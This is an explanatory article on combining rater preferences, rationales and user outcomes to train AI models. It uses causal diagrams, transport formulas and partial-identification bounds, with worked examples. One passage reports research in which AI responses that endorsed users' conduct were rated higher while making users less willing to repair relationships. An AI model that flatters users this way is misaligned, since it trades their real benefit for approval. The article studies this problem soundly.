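# Combining rationales, preferences and outcomes from different populations to train AI systems

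## Rationales, preferences and outcomes as training signals

Companies that build AI language models first train them to predict text and then train them further to answer people well. The second step requires evidence about what counts as a good answer, and much of that evidence comes from people. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and training makes the kind they preferred more likely. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release. People can also provide evidence by giving reasons for their judgements, and so can what happens to them after a conversation, such as whether they pass an exam.

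Rationales, preferences and outcomes usually come from different people. A contractor may explain why one answer is better than another, a subscriber elsewhere clicks on the answer she likes, and a school finds out months later whether its pupils can solve equations alone. Working out whether this evidence is enough to determine what a system's intended users want, or what would benefit them, is a data-fusion problem. *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) uses this term for combining datasets that differ in their population, in how people entered the sample, and in whether anyone ran an experiment. The combined data are sometimes enough, but in other cases no amount of further data of the same kind would help, and researchers can often prove this before collecting any.

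### What each signal records

A preference label records which of two responses a person chose. A rationale is a reason a person states for a judgement about a response. An outcome is what happened to the user afterwards, such as a problem solved or a lesson learned. (The machine-learning term "outcome reward model" means something narrower: as Lambert explains, such a model predicts whether an answer is correct, whatever became of the person who asked.)

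Paid raters supply most of the carefully made labels. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released about 40,000 comparisons that include preferences and rationales but not outcomes. More than 6,400 annotators, recruited by two vendors for the chipmaker Nvidia, picked the better of two responses on a six-step scale and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience in software engineering to judge code. The prompts came from public logs of other people's conversations with chatbots, and the researchers generated new responses. The people who had asked the questions never saw those responses, so no one could record an outcome.

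Users also supply labels when a chatbot shows them two answers side by side or offers a thumbs-up button. A click takes little effort and comes from the people the system is meant to serve, but it doesn't record their reasons.

Rationales cost more to collect than preference labels alone. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) notes that annotating every pair is expensive, and tests training with reasons for only a quarter or a half of the pairs. *GRAM-R²* (2025) uses a smaller share, with about 40,500 examples that include reasons and a million labelled examples that don't. A model trained on the smaller set then wrote reasons for the larger one. These generated reasons could explain the choices, but they are weaker than reasons the chooser gave.

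Outcomes are the scarcest of the three signals. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that platforms rarely learn whether a conversation changed what the user did or helped with the original problem, because finding out requires follow-up. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried following up with a browser extension that asks for a rating straight after a conversation and again when it detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. In two weeks, eight participants produced 182 conversations, 71 of which received a second rating. Trust changed between the two ratings, mostly downwards, and participants gave reasons such as checking the answer against other sources. Eight people are too few to show how common such changes are. A second rating is still an opinion, and doesn't record how the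 trip went. The study also needed users' patience and their consent to software that monitors browsing and email.

The usual result is partial annotation, where each record in a dataset holds only some of the signals of interest. A dataset's source population is the people it came from, and the target population is the people the developer intends to serve. A mathematics tutor for schools illustrates each quantity that matters when the two populations differ.

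| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Prompt | A pupil's question about an equation |
| A | Response, or the pair of responses in a comparison | A full solution and a hint |
| C | Traits of the person | Age, skill at algebra |
| R | Rationale | "The hint let me finish it myself" |
| L | Preference label | The pupil picked the full solution |
| Y | Outcome | Marks on a later test without help |
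| J | Automatic score | A grade from another language model |
| S | Selection node | A mark on a mechanism that may differ between populations, such as how pupils and paid raters judge |
| * | Target population | P*(L) is the distribution of labels among the tutor's own pupils |

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Training involves far more responses than people could ever read. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to score responses, and let its scores guide the training of the language model. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the two responses have scores r1 and r2, then

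P(first preferred) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the first response scores 2.0 and the second 0.6. The difference is 1.4, and sigmoid(1.4) is about 0.80, so the formula predicts that the first response wins about four comparisons in five. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50. In fitting, the developer starts with the choices and searches for the scores that make them most probable.

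Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Pairwise data can therefore identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. A developer who compares responses to the same prompt does not learn whether any of them is good. Lambert notes that a rater still picks a response even when all of them are wrong.

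*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses a second gap of this sort in a richer model, which gives each response both an average reward and a spread around it. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so no number of preference pairs can determine either. The paper's remedy is to add labels showing how often each individual response clears two fixed quality thresholds, which makes it possible to determine both the average and the spread.

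### What raters choose, what users would choose, and what benefits users

A reward model fitted to raters' choices predicts those choices. Developers usually want to use it for something else, and they can easily mistake one target for another.

Raters differ from users in who they are and in what they have to do. Wang and colleagues' guidelines required code annotators to check for sufficient comments and conventional style, which a user who needs a quick script may not care about. Lambert lists as open questions whether preferences from a professional setting carry over to users at all, and whether raters given instructions follow them or their own values.

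Raters may not always hold the preferences they report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or made up an opinion on the spot. When they removed the least consistent annotators from harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, so a rater can consistently apply the wrong meaning. They accept that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse response are probably sound, but they doubt the value-laden ones.

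Even if a developer knew exactly what users would choose, those choices could still differ from what benefits them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom imagined a conflict with another person while others discussed a real one from their own lives. Compared with participants who received disapproving responses, those who received responses endorsing their behaviour rated them 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The experiments measured stated intentions soon after the exchange and did not follow the relationships afterwards. But a system trained on those quality ratings would move towards the responses that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

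*An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* describes a field experiment in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor improved pupils' performance during practice but lowered it once the tutor was taken away. A version with guardrails designed to support learning largely avoided this harm. Performance data from practice alone would have favoured the wrong tutor.

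Even if benefit is a better training target than users' choices, as these examples may suggest, someone has to decide what counts as a benefit, such as whether it is one to apologise to a person who behaved worse than you did. Anderson and colleagues point out that preference learning leaves open whose preferences count and over what horizon. Training on outcomes leaves the same questions open, since a test next week and a career in ten years are both outcomes. They propose an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being, in which users pick the assistant's role and can overrule its advice. This again gives priority to users' choices, though at a higher level, which seems reasonable but is a moral position. Data can be used to measure how far apart the targets are in a given case and how much pursuing one would sacrifice the others, but not to decide which one a system ought to serve.

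### Causal diagrams, confounding and overlap

Once someone has picked a target, whether the records determine it is a factual question, and causal diagrams are the standard tool for answering it. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first may directly influence the second. The diagram below adapts one from *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025).

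```
   C ---------+
   |          |
   v          v
   X -------> L
   |          ^
   v          |
   A ---------+
```

A person's traits C affect the prompt X they write. The prompt affects the system's responses A, and all three affect the label L. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more.

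The problem appears in a hypothetical population of half experts and half novices, who compare a technical and a plain response to the same question about how two drugs interact. Experts pick the technical response 80% of the time and novices 10% of the time. But experts write 90% of the prompts that ask this question, so the technical response wins 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 73% of the logged comparisons. If people were chosen at random to compare the same two responses, the technical one would lose, winning only 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 45% of comparisons.

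The 73% is a conditional probability, P(L | X = x, A = a), the rate among people who happened to be in that situation. The 45% is the probability under an intervention, written P(L | do(X = x, A = a)), where the do-operator means setting a variable from outside. In the diagram, this deletes every arrow that points into that variable, because the person's traits no longer affect which prompt they face.

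A person's traits (C) are a confounder here because they influence both the prompt the person is shown (X) and the label the person gives it (L). Prompt and label are associated partly because the prompt affects the label and partly because of the path X ← C → L, which carries no effect of the prompt on the label. Comparing only people with the same traits blocks that path. In general, holding fixed a common cause, or a variable in the middle of a chain of arrows, blocks the path it lies on. A variable that two arrows on a path point into already blocks that path, and holding it fixed opens the path.

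When a set of measured traits blocks every such back route, Bareinboim and Pearl's adjustment formula recovers the effect of the intervention from ordinary records:

P(L | do(x, a)) = Σ_c P(L | x, a, c) P(c).

The sum weights each group's preference by the group's share of the whole population, while the raw log weights it by the group's share of the people who asked. The raw log's 73% suits a developer whose future users will be the same people who ask this question today, and the sum's 45% suits one who plans to show the answer to everybody. A selection diagram extends this kind of drawing by marking mechanisms that may differ between source and target.

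Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove the arrow from C to X. HelpSteer3 partly achieves this because its raters judged other people's prompts, but its specialist pools reintroduce an arrow because raters with science degrees judged the science questions.

The formula also needs overlap (or positivity), which means that every relevant combination of person, prompt and response can occur in the data. If no novice ever sees the drug question, there is no novice data on that question to put into the formula. The code portion of HelpSteer3 has this problem for a service aimed at beginners, because the vendor required its annotators to have engineering experience. Using those labels for beginners requires assuming that beginners judge as engineers do, which can't be tested with the labels themselves.

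No collection of text strictly satisfies the overlap condition. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that often at most one person scores any given pair of responses. They therefore assume that judgements depend on a modest number of features, such as tone or correctness, and require overlap only among those features. But features can also be hard to separate. If questions about work nearly always get formal answers, the data contain almost no evidence of how people would judge an informal answer to such a question.

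### Identification and estimation

A quantity is identifiable if the stated assumptions and unlimited data from the available distributions leave only one possible value for it. In Bareinboim and Pearl's formal definition, this means that any two complete models of the world that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data must also give the same value for the quantity. A single pair that gives different values is therefore enough to show that the quantity is not identifiable.

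The drug question is an example of such a pair if the log doesn't record who is an expert. In one world, experts pick the technical response 80% of the time and novices 10%, as before. In the other, everybody picks it 73% of the time. Both worlds produce the same log, with 73% of labels for the technical response. But if the question were given to people at random, they would pick the technical response 45% of the time in the first world and 73% in the second.

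Estimation is the separate problem of getting close to a quantity with a finite number of records. With 100 independent labels, the standard error of the 73% is about 4.4 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.4. The larger log makes the 73% very precise but doesn't help us distinguish between the two worlds. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that acts as a judge and favours long responses. Without unbiased human labels for comparison, judging more examples only makes the biased estimate more precise.

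Even when a quantity cannot be identified, the data may still limit its possible values. Suppose that the log does record expertise but that no novice ever asked the drug question. The novices' rate could then be anything from 0 to 100%, which puts the answer for the whole population between 40% and 90%. Narrowing that range requires labels from novices or an assumption about them. Any conclusion about whether a quantity can be identified also depends on the diagram, where each missing arrow is an assumption. Some of these assumptions imply patterns that can be tested in the data, but others have to rest on what is known about how the records were produced.

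## Carrying preferences from paid raters to users

Suppose a company runs an accounting assistant and wants to know whether its users would choose a detailed or a brief answer to a common question. It has no labels from users, but it has an experiment in which paid raters compared the two answers, and a sign-up form on which users state whether they are accounting experts. Novice raters chose the detailed answer 40% of the time, and expert raters chose it 90% of the time. Novices make up 80% of the raters and 30% of the users.

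Raters preferred the detailed answer in 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.50 of the comparisons. Weighting the same two rates by the users' expertise gives 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.75. A reward model fitted to the raw labels would therefore score the two answers equally, even though three in four users would pick the detailed one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the users' rate corresponds to a reward about 1.1 higher for the detailed answer.

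Demographers have reweighted group rates like this for more than a century. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when the method gives the right answer. In some cases, getting the right answer from the same numbers requires a different calculation.

### Selection nodes and what a missing one assumes

A selection diagram is a causal diagram that represents two populations. Each variable has a mechanism, the process that sets its value from the variables with arrows into it and from background factors outside the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim add an arrow from a selection node, S, to every variable whose mechanism or background factors might differ between the populations. In the accounting case, S points to expertise.

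```
   S
   |
   v
   C ------+
   |       |
   v       v
   A ----> L
```

The arrow from C to A is there because the live assistant gives experts more technical answers. It is absent from the raters' experiment, where the company decided which answers people compared.

Adding a node is the cautious choice because it only allows that a mechanism may differ, while leaving one out makes the strong assumption that the mechanism is the same in both populations. Here, leaving out the node at L assumes that a novice rater and a novice user who see the same two answers are equally likely to choose the detailed one, and that the same holds for experts. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) uses the same convention and applies these diagrams to systems that learn by trial and error.

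This assumption is doubtful because raters follow guidelines and judge answers to other people's questions. The company can't tell from raters' labels alone, however many it collects, whether raters judge differently from users. It could check by asking a few hundred novice users to compare the same two answers. If they chose the detailed one 25% of the time, the difference from 40% would be too large to be due to chance, and the company would have to add a node at L.

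A company that put a selection node at every variable would avoid this error but could learn nothing about its users from its raters. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that knowing which mechanisms are the same in both populations takes more than drawing a diagram of one. Selection nodes also describe only differences between populations, so they don't cover raters dropping out of a study, which affects who is in the data.

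### Deriving the transport formula

A quantity is transportable if it is identifiable from the source data, the target data and the selection diagram together. The company wants P*(L | do(a)), the probability that a user chooses the detailed answer when the company shows both. The symbol s* denotes the value of S that stands for the users. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2023) sets out the five-step derivation for a general treatment and outcome.

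1. P*(L | do(a)) = P(L | do(a), s*). This is only a change of notation, since setting S to s* means looking at users.
2. = Σ_c P(L | do(a), c, s*) P(c | do(a), s*). Ordinary probability allows us to split users into novices and experts and add up the parts.
3. = Σ_c P(L | do(a), c) P(c | do(a), s*). The company sets A, so we delete the arrow into it. The only remaining path from S to L then runs through C, and holding C fixed blocks it. Among people with the same expertise, it makes no difference to the label whether they are raters or users, and s* drops out of the first factor.
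4. = Σ_c P(L | do(a), c) P(c | s*). Showing people two answers doesn't change the expertise they arrived with, so do(a) drops out of the second factor.
5. = Σ_c P(L | do(a), c) P*(c). This is again a change of notation.

The last line is a transport formula. It combines the preference rates for each level of expertise in the raters' experiment with the shares of novices and experts among the users. P(L | do(a), c) is a shared conditional, meaning a conditional distribution the company assumes is the same in the source and the target. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables S-admissible if holding it fixed blocks every path from the selection nodes to the outcome, as holding expertise fixed does here.

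Dropping s* and dropping do(a) both use the do-calculus, three rules Pearl devised for rewriting probabilities that involve interventions. One rule lets us drop an observation, another lets us replace an intervention with an observation, and the third lets us drop an intervention. Each applies only when the diagram shows that certain paths are blocked.

The formula also requires overlap, meaning here that there are some raters at each level of expertise. It doesn't require raters and users to receive similar answers in daily life. Any difference in those answers would appear as a node pointing at A, and the company can ignore that node because the experiment sets A.

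Hünermund and Bareinboim apply the formula to a randomised trial of extra tutoring for schoolchildren in two Indian cities, Vadodara and Mumbai. The programme improved mathematics scores by similar amounts in both cities but improved language scores less in Mumbai, where families were richer on average and children already read better. If income is the only relevant difference between the cities, the effect in Mumbai is the average of the effects at each income level in Vadodara, weighted by Mumbai's income distribution.

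### When the populations report expertise differently

Now suppose that 20% of raters and 20% of users are experts. The raters' vendor tested them, so their recorded expertise is accurate. The users' sign-up form unlocks advanced features for anyone who ticks "expert", so all the experts and many novices tick it, making up 70% of users. The selection node now points at reported expertise, Z, instead of expertise itself.

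```
   S ----> Z
           ^
           |
   +------ C ------+
   |               |
   v               v
   A ------------> L
```

The report has no effect on which answer a person prefers. Once the company sets A, no open path connects S to L, and the transport formula is simply

P*(L | do(a)) = P(L | do(a)).

The right answer is therefore the raters' own 0.50. Reweighting by the report would give 0.75, which is 25 percentage points too high. This happens because a tick means different things in the two groups. Of every 100 users, 70 tick the box, but only 20 of those are experts. About 54% of the users who tick the box choose the detailed answer ((20 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.40) / 70), compared with 90% of the raters on record as experts.

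In Pearl and Bareinboim's version of this case, a researcher wants to apply the results of a medical trial in Los Angeles to New York. Age affects how people respond to the treatment, but the data include only language skill, which depends on age. If the two cities have the same age distribution and differ only in how early people acquire the skill, the researcher should carry over the average effect unchanged. If the age distributions differ, the average effect may differ too.

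The company faces the same problem, because its data would look the same whether 70% of its users are experts or 70% merely tick the box. It could resolve this by giving a sample of users the test that the raters took. If expertise and reporting habits both differ, neither formula is exactly right, and the company needs the users' tested expertise for the weighting.

### When the populations differ in what happens after the answer

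Raters may also behave differently from users once they see an answer. Suppose that expertise plays no role this time, and let M be whether a person reads the detailed answer to the end. Only raters are instructed to finish, so the selection node points at M, which lies between the answers and the label.

```
           S
           |
           v
   A ----> M ----> L
   |               ^
   +---------------+
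```

People who finish choose the detailed answer 70% of the time, and people who stop early choose it 20% of the time. Of the raters, 90% finish, so the detailed answer wins 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 65% of their comparisons. Of the users who see these answers, 40% finish. The calculation for users splits them by whether they finish:

P*(L | do(a)) = Σ_m P*(L | do(a), m) P*(m | do(a)) = Σ_m P(L | do(a), m) P*(m | a).

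The first factor is the same for users as for raters because holding A and M fixed blocks the path from S to L. The second factor can be estimated from ordinary records instead of an intervention if nothing influences both which answers users see and whether they finish them. The share of users who would choose the detailed answer is then 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 40%, even though most raters chose it.

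The weight has to be P*(m | a), the finishing rate for these particular answers, not P*(m), the finishing rate across everything users read. If most answers are short and users finish 80% of them, using P*(m) would give 60% and lead the company to choose the wrong answer.

If the assistant gives long answers mainly to patient readers, the users' records will overstate how many people in general would finish one. Pearl and Bareinboim note that a second experiment can then supply P*(m | do(a)), though it usually costs more. It may cost little for a company that runs its own service, because the company can vary answers at random and record how far people scroll without asking anyone for a label.

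### When no formula exists

The calculation for reading fails if interest in accounting makes people both finish long answers and like them. A rater who finishes may only be doing the job, while a user who finishes is probably interested. Users who finish then like detail more than raters who finish, so the 70% no longer applies to users. In the diagram, arrows from S and from interest would both point into M, so holding M fixed would open a path from S through interest to L.

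The fourth selection diagram in Bareinboim and Pearl's article on data fusion shows this problem for a trait that people bring with them. A hidden common cause influences both the trait and the outcome, and the effect is not transportable however many samples a researcher collects. In the accounting case, the hidden cause could be curiosity, H.

```
   S ----> C <---- H
           |       |
           v       |
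   A ----> L <-----+
```

Holding expertise (C) fixed opens the path S → C ← H → L, as Hünermund and Bareinboim explain for a diagram of the same kind. Letting expertise vary doesn't help, because S then influences L through C. The problem is already visible in the original numbers, which are consistent with two different possible worlds.

The company would have the same data in either of two worlds. In the first, learning accounting makes people want detail and curiosity has no effect on their choice, so the reweighting is correct and 75% of users choose the detailed answer. In the second, only curiosity matters. Half of all raters are curious and always choose the detailed answer, and the rest never do. Curious people are more likely to take up accounting, so 90% of expert raters and 40% of novice raters are curious. The users include more experts only because employers sent people on courses,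 whether or not they were curious. Half of the users are therefore curious, the same share as among raters, and 50% choose the detailed answer.

The company could use labels from users to tell these worlds apart, as long as no hidden factor influences both which answers users see and how they judge them. If one does, even unlimited user logs and an unlimited experiment on raters may not be enough. An experiment on users would be enough, but then the company wouldn't need the raters.

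*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proves a failure of this kind for the smallest diagram in which it can happen. The diagram contains a treatment, an outcome it affects, a hidden cause of both, and a selection node at the outcome. The proof constructs two models that match on all the available data but differ on the target.

An example with thumbs-up ratings illustrates the models. In each population, half the people are used to technical answers and half to plain ones, and nobody records who is used to which. The live service always gives people the style they are used to. Raters are tired of that style and give a thumbs-up only to the other one. Users in world 1 give a thumbs-up only to the style they are used to, while users in world 2 give a thumbs-up to both.

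| Share giving a thumbs-up | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters, in ordinary logs | 0% | 0% |
| Raters, when an experiment sets the style | 50% | 50% |
| Users, in ordinary logs | 100% | 100% |
| Users, if everyone got technical answers | 50% | 100% |

Without an experiment on users, a researcher could observe only the first three rows. These rows are identical in the two worlds, so no analysis of them could determine the last row.

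### The completeness result

Finding a formula or a pair of disagreeing worlds by hand is hard for larger diagrams. Bareinboim and Pearl's algorithm automates the search. It breaks the target quantity into smaller factors and tries to obtain each one, either unchanged from the source's experiments or from observations of the target. It returns a transport formula if it can obtain every factor. Otherwise, it returns the part of the diagram responsible for the failure, which they call an s-hedge.

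They prove that any formula the algorithm returns is correct, and that the algorithm is complete, meaning it finds a formula whenever one exists. When it fails, there are always two worlds like those in the table, so neither a larger sample nor a cleverer derivation would help. The do-calculus is complete in the same sense.

The guarantee holds only if the diagram is correct. If a company leaves out a selection node that belongs there, the algorithm will return a wrong formula without warning. Completeness also doesn't help with small samples. Pearl and Bareinboim list other complications their analysis leaves aside, including measurement error and uncertainty about the diagram.

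When the algorithm fails for a quantity, a company may still be able to transport it by assuming more. The proofs allow any arrow to stand for any relationship, however irregular, and a company might instead assume, for instance, that two influences on the label simply add up. Otherwise, the data may still give a range for the quantity, as with the drug question.

The formulas also help with planning because they show what to measure. In the original accounting case, the company needs to measure its users' expertise but doesn't need any of their labels. Pearl (2012) makes a similar point about prediction in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*: if only one mechanism has changed in a new environment, it is enough to relearn that one and keep the rest.

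### Combining several sources

Several sources together can sometimes determine a quantity that none of them determines alone. Suppose the company now wants to know how often users file an error-free tax return after receiving instructions in numbered steps. Let M indicate whether a person follows every step and Y whether the return is error-free.

The company has two sources. Source *a* is an experiment on its customers abroad, who follow instructions about as often as users at home but file under different tax rules, so its selection node points at Y. Source *b* is an experiment on paid testers at home, whom the company randomly told to follow all the steps or to skip some. The testers file under the same tax rules as ordinary users at home but differ from them in their willingness to follow instructions, so the selection node for *b* points at M.

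The experiment abroad can't reveal how often returns succeed under the home rules, and the testers can't reveal how many users would follow the steps. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, derive the formula that joins two such sources:

P*(Y | do(a)) = Σ_m P_a(m | do(a)) P_b(Y | do(m)).

If 60% of customers abroad follow every step, and testers file correctly 80% of the time when they follow every step and 30% of the time when they don't, the share of users at home who file correctly is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 60%.

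The derivation splits users according to M, then needs two assumptions about the diagram. First, the instructions must affect the return only through whether people follow them, so we can drop do(a) from the factor for Y. Second, nothing hidden may influence both M and Y, so that people who choose to follow the steps do as well as people told to follow them. But careful people probably both follow instructions and make fewer mistakes, so the company would want to measure carefulness before trusting the 60%.

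Checking each source separately would have suggested that the question has no answer. Bareinboim and Pearl therefore extend the algorithm to search across all the sources at once, and prove that this version is also complete. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) applies the same idea to choosing interventions for a target population. It overlays the selection nodes for every source on one diagram and uses the source data to help make the choice.

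The usual alternative is to average the results of the studies, giving more weight to the larger or more precise ones. Pearl complains that this is "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". Averaging the success rates of the foreign customers and the testers would give a number that doesn't describe either group or the users at home. But studies that can't determine the target may still help with part of the calculation. In one of Pearl's examples, a study has a different mix of people from the target but shares its other mechanisms, so the study's data make the estimates of those mechanisms more precise.

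### When nobody knows the diagram

All of this requires a diagram, and critics object that nobody has one. *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2012) contains an exchange between Gelman and Bareinboim that drew dozens of comments. One commenter, Matt, wrote "You never know the graph", and argued that with more than a handful of variables, even experts can rule out only a small part of the possible diagrams. Another, Jared, asked how a researcher could tell whether one more arrow would overturn the conclusion.

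Bareinboim answered that a researcher who knows nothing can easily represent that by connecting every variable to every other, and is then no worse off than someone who uses no diagram. Matt objected that causal diagrams can't contain loops, so even a fully connected one assumes an order among the variables.

That objection is weaker for preference data, where the order is mostly known. People have their traits before they see an answer, and they see the answer before they judge it. The worry about missing arrows is much more serious. In the accounting case, one unrecorded trait such as curiosity is enough to make the 75% unreliable, and a company is unlikely to be able to rule out every such trait. Pearl and Bareinboim defend diagrams by observing that researchers who avoid stating assumptions still make them, preferring to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

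#### Multilevel models

Gelman, a statistician, prefers multilevel models. In such a model each group has its own rate, and the groups' rates vary around a common average. The estimate for one group is a compromise between its own data and that average, which statisticians call partial pooling. In the simplest version, the weight on a group's own data is

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²),

where n is the number of labels from the group, σ² is the variance of a single label and τ² is the variance between groups.

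Suppose that 100 users have compared the two answers and 75 chose the detailed one, while the average across several groups of raters is 50%. The variance of a single label is about 0.25. If groups typically differ by 5 percentage points (τ = 0.05), then w is 0.5 and the estimate for users is 62.5%. The estimate is about 73.5% if groups typically differ by 20 points, and about 51% if they differ by one point.

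Gelman calls the variance between groups the key parameter, and holds that results from one population can always inform estimates for another if there is some connection between them. His approach doesn't class any such results as "not transportable". He wants to pool data as well as possible and is not particularly concerned about guaranteeing unbiased estimates. Bareinboim replied that when the data don't identify an effect, the Bayesian answer remains spread over a range however large the sample grows, and the shape of that spread depends on the analyst's starting assumptions.

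A multilevel model replaces the diagram with the assumption that the groups are similar enough to share a distribution after adjusting for their known differences. It also needs enough groups to estimate τ, the variation between them. With one group of raters and one of users, the analyst would mostly have to assume τ. The model's estimates also still depend on what the sign-up form measures. If reported expertise is a predictor and there are no labels from users, the model will estimate about 75% whether users are really experts or just tick the box. Gelman's approach seems most useful when a company has many groups and at least some labels from its users, and cares more about a good estimate on average than about a guarantee in each case.

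#### Searching for an adjustment set without a diagram

Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, try to let data do some of the work of the diagram. Their method combines an experiment in the source with ordinary records from the target. It looks for a set of traits, Z, that passes two tests at once: holding Z fixed must remove the differences between populations that matter for the outcome, and it must also remove the confounding in the target's records. For such a set,

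P(L | do(a), z) = P*(L | a, z).

The left side comes from the raters' experiment and the right side from the users' logs, so a company can compare them. The method starts by giving each candidate set of traits a 50% chance of being valid. It updates that probability by comparing how well the users' logs predict the raters' experiment with how well a model that ignores the logs predicts it. It adds or removes one trait at a time until the prediction stops improving. The method returns no estimate unless the best set's probability of being valid exceeds a threshold, which was 50% in the experiments.

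The hardest requirement to meet is labels from the target, which the accounting company doesn't have. If it had them, and a valid set existed, the users' logs would already identify the answer. The company would then use the raters' experiment to find and check the set, and to make the estimate more precise.

The method also assumes that independence in the data reflects the structure of the diagram, not coincidence. The error from confounding among users must not exactly cancel the error from differences between the populations, because the two sides of the equation would then match despite both errors. The method misses some cases that could be solved if the diagram were known. If expertise accounts for the difference between raters and users but the users' logs are confounded, the search finds no valid set, even though the transport formula still works.

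Lelova and colleagues tested the method on data from a marketing experiment with about 64,000 customers, altering some customers' outcomes so that no valid set of traits existed. When the alteration affected a subgroup with 29% of the customers, the method correctly rejected the full set of traits in all 20 runs, even with only 50 people in the experimental sample. When it affected 15% of the customers, the method rejected the set in 5 of 20 runs with 50 people and 10 of 20 with 1,000, but did reject it with the full data. A company whose users differ from its raters mainly in one small group could therefore get an estimate when it should have got none.

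## Three datasets that share no complete record

A transport formula can apply a relationship from one population to another only if someone has recorded that relationship. But developers often have preferences in one dataset, rationales in a second and outcomes in a third, with no way to match the entries.

Suppose an internet provider runs an assistant that helps customers repair their home connections. The provider takes three large random samples of last month's conversations. Paid raters compare the assistant's responses in the first sample with a standard reply and prefer the assistant's response 60% of the time. Network engineers write down what was good or bad about the responses in the second. The provider phones the customers in the third a week later and learns that the response solved the problem for 70% of them. To protect customers' privacy, it then deletes everything except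 the preference labels, the engineers' reasons and the outcomes.

The provider wants to train the assistant on the raters' preferences, so it needs to know how often a response that raters prefer also helps. The samples come from the same conversations and are large enough for us to ignore sampling error, so the only difficulty is that no record contains more than one signal.

### What separate files leave open

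The shares of preferred and helpful responses add up to 130%, so at least 30% of responses must be both. At most 60% can be both, because raters preferred only 60%. In general,

max(0, P(L=1) + P(Y=1) − 1) ≤ P(L=1, Y=1) ≤ min(P(L=1), P(Y=1)).

Dividing by 0.6 gives the chance that a preferred response helps, which lies anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

| | Least overlap | Independence | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
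| Responses both preferred and helpful | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| Preferred responses that help | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Other responses that help | 100% | 70% | 25% |

The files can't be used to tell whether preferred responses work more often than the others. If the overlap is as small as possible, training on preferences would favour responses that fail half the time over responses that always work. The engineers' reasons don't narrow the range, because they aren't linked to the labels or the outcomes.

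These bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower range follows from the same data. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) derives sharp bounds for a similar problem, in which one dataset records what people say they would choose and another records what people chose. With finite samples, the ends of the range are uncertain, and *Semiparametric Inference for Partially Identifiable Data Fusion Estimands via Double Machine Learning* (2025) develops methods to measure it. Larger samples reduce that uncertainty but don't shrink the range to a single value.

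A variable that appears in both files can narrow the range. Suppose the provider had also recorded whether each fault was simple or complex, and half were simple. Raters preferred 90% of the responses about simple faults and 30% of those about complex ones. The responses solved 95% of simple faults and 45% of complex ones. Applying the inequality to each type separately and averaging the results puts the overlap between 42.5% and 60%, so between 71% and 100% of preferred responses solve the fault.

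Nearly all of this improvement comes from simple faults, where almost every response works. For complex faults, the chance that a preferred response helps could still be anything from 0 to 100%. Training compares responses to the same question, so the provider needs to know how often preferred responses help within each type of fault, and the shared variable can't help with that.

Correlations between scores are just as loosely constrained. Suppose that raters score responses, the provider measures how much each connection improved, and both files include a measure W of how specific the instructions were. W has a correlation of 0.8 with the raters' scores and 0.6 with the improvement. Three correlations can occur together only if the determinant of their correlation matrix isn't negative, which requires

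ρ(L,Y) = ρ(W,L)ρ(W,Y) ± √[(1 − ρ(W,L)²)(1 − ρ(W,Y)²)]

at the two ends of the range. Here that is 0.48 ± 0.48, so the correlation between the raters' scores and the improvement could be anything from 0 to 0.96. In an example from Rässler (2004), in *Data Fusion*, even correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with the shared variable leave the third between about 0.46 and 0.98.

### Statistical matching

Organisations that need a single complete file often build one by statistical matching. For each record in one file, an analyst finds a record in another with similar values of the shared variables and copies the missing entry from it. The National Research Council's *Improving Information for Social Policy Decisions* (1991) notes that analysts had used the technique for over two decades. Rässler describes how market researchers use it to combine surveys of what people buy with surveys of what they read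 and watch.

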